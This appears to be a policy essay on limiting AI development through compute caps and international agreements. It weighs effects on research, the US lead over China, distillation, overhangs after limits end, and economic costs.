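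The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Excluding improvements that took very few operations, the operations used for each improvement have risen 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used has risen 2.1-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, developing the median improvement would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow the search for new methods, but a fixed cap would not stop researchers from using known methods that need less compute.

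Barnett's test shows whether each improvement, taken alone, would fit under a cap. A company-wide cap on research compute would instead limit how many ideas the company can try. Under the invented cap of 10^28 FLOP a year used earlier, a company could run 10,000 projects of 10^24 FLOP each per year. It would have to choose its projects more carefully, and nobody has measured how many good ideas it would miss.

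The main opposing argument is that some important methods work only in large models. Calero's example is reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. He thinks this would not have worked in a model the size of GPT-2, however much compute researchers devoted to it, and that developers need frontier-scale runs to test new training methods. Barnett's results don't contradict Calero's claim about reasoning, because reasoning came from post-training, which Barnett's sample excludes. The transformer fits both views, since it took little compute to invent but its advantage over older designs is far greater in large models.

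Automated research could make compute limits less effective. Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, as AI systems took over more of the research. For this to happen in his model, AI must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will limit overall progress. It must also get more research out of each chip, or the fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over the new tasks.

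He expresses each requirement as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in research staff, both as logarithms:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to keep progress accelerating. The ratio for capability has a much wider margin, at 3.45. Both requirements hold in 49% of his simulations, which he says is not a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

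The number of chips doesn't appear in either ratio, so in this model a government that halved the chips available for research would slow the process but could not turn acceleration into deceleration. But Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. If automated researchers have plenty of ideas but must wait for chips to test them, a cap on R&D compute would slow progress more than the model implies.

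### Rivals outside the limit

Whether the United States would lose its lead over China if a limit applied only to American companies depends on how large that lead is and what produces it. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that the true lead is about two months longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

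The Institute for Progress estimates, as ChinaTalk reports, that the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of this through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation also has ordinary uses, and CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

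If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The table uses this rate to estimate how much of its lead the US would lose under a limit. It assumes that Chinese compute stays the same and that distillation always recovers half of the lead.

| Cut in US compute | Remaining US advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
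| None | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Nine-tenths | 1.6-fold | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The lead would shrink to these levels gradually, since US companies would keep the models they had already trained. The conversion from compute advantage to lead time is also uncertain. The Institute for Progress gives different figures in its own policy report: a tenfold compute advantage and a lead of about eight months, which would grow by about seven months if distillation stopped. On those figures, a tenfold advantage is worth about 15 months without distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years.

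ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, even without an agreement with China. It expects restrictions on compute or automated research to erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. If US companies instead delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from six months later, so the gap might stay about the same. But delaying releases wouldn't slow model development inside US companies.

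The conclusion about compute restrictions seems reasonable for moderate cuts but is doubtful for the AI Futures Project's floors, which would cut OpenAI's research compute by about 90% and, according to the table, leave a lead of about a month over China. An error of a few months in any of the estimates would put China ahead.

The strongest counterargument ChinaTalk considers is that Chinese companies use their compute better. If so, their progress depends less on American models, and they would keep advancing while the United States slowed. ChinaTalk doesn't find this convincing, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese innovations spread to the United States. But a limit on R&D compute would remove much of the advantage in experiments. Barnett also thinks countries facing US export controls probably already have enough hardware for the kind of research he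 studied.

How much distillation matters is also disputed. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples. That shows distillation can work well, although the examples came from DeepSeek's own strongest model, not an American one. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is useful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the impact of the campaigns Anthropic has reported as very mixed and hard to judge from outside.

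ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save effort. Chinese companies can also copy proven methods, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following the Americans is worth more than 6.5 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that copying innovations or training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up. To overtake the leaders, a company has to improve its own algorithms and data faster than they do.

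US companies have begun to restrict distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut data harvesting by 90 to 99%, though they may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. It expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access through foreign intermediaries, and customers can still see a coding agent's actions even when the company hides the agent's reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap between US and Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and companies restrict distillation.

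A longer lead might not persuade the United States to slow down. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She thinks the answer depends less on benchmarks than on a general fear of losing to China, so any lead may seem too small.

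### What builds up under a limit

If a limit holds back AI but not the chips or methods behind it, developers may be able to advance very quickly once the limit ends. This stored potential is called an overhang, and Calero uses it to argue against short pauses. He wants to gain time in the "critical window", when AI is close enough to dangerous capabilities for safety research and other preparations to be most useful.

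Suppose the critical window is two years away and would last one year at normal speed. A six-month pause now would delay the window without lengthening it. If developers were still catching up from the pause when they reached the window, they could pass through it in less than a year. Halving the speed of development throughout the window would make it last two years. Calero therefore favours a long slowdown, such as a gradually rising cap on training compute, although he accepts that a full pause could be right if nobody can tell in advance where the danger begins.

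The size of the overhang depends on what the limit covers. Under a cap on FLOP, developers can use better methods immediately, so only the potential for larger runs builds up. Under a ban on models above a certain capability, unused improvements in methods build up too. If training compute and efficiency kept growing at their earlier rates of fivefold and threefold a year, the overhang after six months would be 2.2-fold under the FLOP cap and 3.9-fold under the capability ban. After three years, it would be 125-fold under the cap and about 3,400-fold under the ban.

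A large overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to exceed the limit, and each would gain more by doing so.

The three-year figures assume that everything outside the limit continues as before, which is unlikely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes for what happens after a limit ends. Developers could quickly catch up to where they would have been, or they could resume their old rate of progress and never make up the lost time. The paper predicts something in between, partly because developers learn from each run. A company would probably do better with 10^28 FLOP if it had trained a model with 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investors and researchers, and provide tools for further research. All of these would grow more slowly under a limit.

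Calero adds that hardware would improve more slowly under a long limit, since chipmakers would have fewer orders and they learn by producing in large volumes. Companies are also short of chips, so they may have few idle ones to stockpile. If progress eventually slowed for other reasons, such as physical constraints on the size of training runs, the government could keep the limit until then, and little would be left to release when it ended. He isn't confident about any of this, because it depends on how much the industry would cut its investment.

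Allocation floors would keep demand for chips high, because companies could go on expanding to serve customers. If the AI Futures Project's floors lapsed and OpenAI went from the permitted 5% back to using half of its chips for R&D, its capability research could have ten times as much compute without any new chips. Letting companies keep adding chips limits the harm to customers, but it also makes the overhang easy to release. AI 2040's plan to let supervised compute grow would have a similar weakness.

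An overhang is harmful only if developers can exploit it quickly. That could happen if the limit expired on a set date, a court struck it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightened a government into repealing it. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what will follow the limit, and suggests raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs.

### When should a limit be relaxed?

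Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how an agreement between the NATO countries and China could end. He assumes the agreement limits the compute used to train a model and raises that limit in steps as the parties meet certain conditions. Treaties offer little guidance on what those conditions should be. He examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and none lists achievements that would bring the agreement to an end. They mostly set rules for a country that wants to leave early.

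Finke rates each kind of condition on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the parties have met it. Sovereignty is a country's freedom to change its mind, and precedent is a record of success in earlier treaties. He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
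|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries have set up a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

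The most accurate condition is hard to define. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues suggest several candidates, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, expert consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A council of experts could judge these, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter most. Finke also considers technical tests, such as whether a capable model produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it. He doesn't think any single test would be enough.

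An absence of incidents is easier to check but could mislead in either direction. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident deliberately, and a good record with today's models is weak evidence that much more capable ones would be safe.

Finke therefore recommends applying the limit first and working out the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new international organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

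A FLOP limit would weaken while the organisation was still operating, because AI methods would become more efficient. If efficiency rose threefold a year, a run at the limit at the end of the fifth year would achieve as much as one using 243 times the compute with the methods available at the start. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under such a limit. The organisation would therefore also need the power to lower the limit, or the parties would have to set it low enough to account for five years of improvements in methods. A fixed end date also encourages companies to stockpile chips beforehand if they expect the agreement to lapse.

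Finke would let a country leave the agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members would have time to respond before it finished building. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI, because such clauses have caused trouble before. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other countries still dispute whether it was valid.

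### What a limit would cost

The biggest drawback of a limit is probably losing the benefits of better models. The Institute for Progress mentions faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. How much is lost depends on how long the limit lasts and on what those models could have achieved, which nobody can measure in advance.

How much a limit would harm existing applications depends on what it covers. A ban on new data centres would affect every use of AI, including specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little danger. Calero adds that a ban would slow the spread of weaker AI, giving institutions less chance to practise with it before stronger systems arrive. A flat tax on AI use similarly discourages uses that help workers as well as those that replace them.

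A limit on research compute would leave existing models running and could make them cheaper to use for a while. If OpenAI had to raise the share of its compute that serves outside customers from about half to 70%, those customers would get about 40% more compute, and prices would probably fall. Later, users would have worse models than they would have had without the limit.

Investors would react sooner, because much of the money going into chips and data centres depends on investors expecting better models. A strict cap could severely damage the industry. A high tax on AI services would drive some customers to open-weight models, which, as Calero notes, companies can run on their own machines. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

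For the same reason, US companies could lose customers in a slowdown without Chinese companies earning much from it. ChinaTalk expects US companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and most of them let anyone download their best models for free.

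Within the United States, company caps allow other developers to catch up with the leaders, which might lower prices and give customers more choice. It would also leave more companies close to the frontier, which AI Impacts considers a drawback because the leaders would have less time to spare for safety before a competitor overtook them.
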